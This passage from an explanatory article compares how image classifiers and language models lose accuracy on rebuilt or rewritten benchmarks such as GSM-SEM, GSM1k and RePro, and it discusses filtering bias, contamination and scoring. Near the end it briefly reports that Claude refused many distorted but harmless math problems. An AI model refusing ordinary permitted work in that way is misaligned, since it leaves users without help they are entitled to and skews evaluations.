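The last column is much stronger evidence, because the drops in accuracy are far too large to be due to chance. This test is closer to adversarial examples than to V2, since the researchers designed the added clause to mislead. Some of these clauses might also make a person hesitate. In one question, the buyer plans to give away some of the loaves and muffins, and o1-preview and o1-mini both left these out when comparing the costs.

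Newer models still lose points. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, used language models to rewrite the story of each problem while keeping its numbers and answer, so that bacteria infecting a population might become a rumour spreading. They tested 14 models on these rewrites and on GSM-Plus, an earlier set of altered problems, some of which require different calculations. The table gives the change in accuracy against GSM8K, in points:

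| Model | Paraphrased | New names and numbers | New story | GSM-Plus | GSM-Plus with new story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, medium effort | −0.1 | −1.3 | −2.6 | −3.8 | −9.1 |
| o3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −5.1 | −9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 | −0.9 | −3.5 | −4.2 | −11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.1 | −3.4 | −6.8 | −5.8 | −13.1 |

All 14 models did significantly worse on the rewritten stories, but the filter inflates the losses. If three other models all solved a rewritten problem, Singh and colleagues kept it only if its wording was neither too close to the original nor too far from it. This removes easy problems more often than hard ones, as the ResNet-50 filter did for ImageNet-A. Under the strictest setting, which drops every problem that all three models solved, the average relative loss reached about 28%. The rewrites also keep the original answer, so a model that had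 memorised answers could still be right. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of this loss.

Other tests from 2026 also found that the losses depend heavily on the model. *RePro* (2026) rewrites problems from the harder MATH collection and verifies the results with proofs. The small model Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level, while some models gained, often because the new wording was clearer. *RePro* also found almost no correlation between how much the wording or numbers changed and how much accuracy fell. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical distortions to the text of competition problems, much as ImageNet-C distorts pictures. The strongest closed models mostly kept their accuracy, but models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% on average.

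### Where text and images agree

| Image classifiers | Language models |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly every model loses accuracy on a rebuilt test | Large losses on SQuAD questions about Reddit posts and product reviews, almost none on new Wikipedia questions. On GSM1k, some families lose and the strongest models don't |
| Old scores predict new ones closely on many variants | Also true of the rebuilt SQuAD sets and most of BOSS. On HANS, models with equal scores differ by up to 66 points |
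| Design, size and most robustness methods leave a model on the line | The same for question answering |
| Zero-shot models are above the line, and fine-tuning lowers them towards it | The same for question answering |
| Years of reusing the test did little visible harm | The same for SQuAD, but several model families appear overfitted to GSM8K |
| People lose under 1 point on V2, models 5 to 8 under the same scoring | People lose up to 3 points on the rebuilt SQuAD sets, models up to 17 on average |
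| A test filtered against one model becomes easier for better ones | The same for SWAG |

Language models follow the ImageNet pattern most closely when the experimental set-up is most like ImageNet's. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD share a training set, an answer format and an in-distribution test, as ImageNet models do. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that the two fields may share a mechanism. The difficulty model by Recht and colleagues would be one candidate, since it isn't specific to images.

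### Why the vision method is hard to copy

Effective robustness is measured from a line fitted to ordinary models, which Taori and colleagues could define as models trained on the usual 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. Chat models have no such common training set. A model above the line might have a better training method, or its developer might have included more text like the shifted test in the training data. Shi and colleagues could separate these explanations for CLIP models with their two-test method only because they knew what each model had trained on.

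It is also unclear what the ID test would be. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two OOD datasets are unfamiliar to the models it tests. Even a freshly altered problem may not be new to a model. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested three models on GSM8K templates with new names and numbers and found accuracy changes of −4.6, −0.7 and −1.8 points. It cautions that the templates come from GSM8K, so nobody can establish that the problems were absent from training, and that generating more versions does not increase the number of templates beyond 100.

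Zhang and colleagues lacked a baseline, so they compared GSM8K and GSM1k scores with the line of equal accuracy. This comparison is valid only if the two tests are equally hard, so they needed the timed trials with people. ImageNet-V2 failed a similar check when Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes, and most altered tests for language models have not been checked with comparable trials.

Scoring free text is awkward here, as it was when chat models classified ImageNet pictures. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) because some models reached the old limit before finishing. Singh and colleagues added a language model as a judge after finding that a simple program missed valid answers. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Claude refused many of the distorted problems, which lowers its score but does not show that it could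 not solve them.

A rebuilt test also stops being new sooner for language models. An ImageNet classifier trained on the usual pictures in 2026 has still never seen V2, but a chat model's training text may include any test on the web. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept GSM1k private and committed to releasing it by June 2025 at the latest, along with some extra problems held back in case the set leaked earlier. *ReverseMath* (2026) instead proposes generating new problems by hiding one of the numbers in an old problem, stating the old answer, and asking for the hidden number. That number is already known, so nobody has to write or check the new answer by hand.
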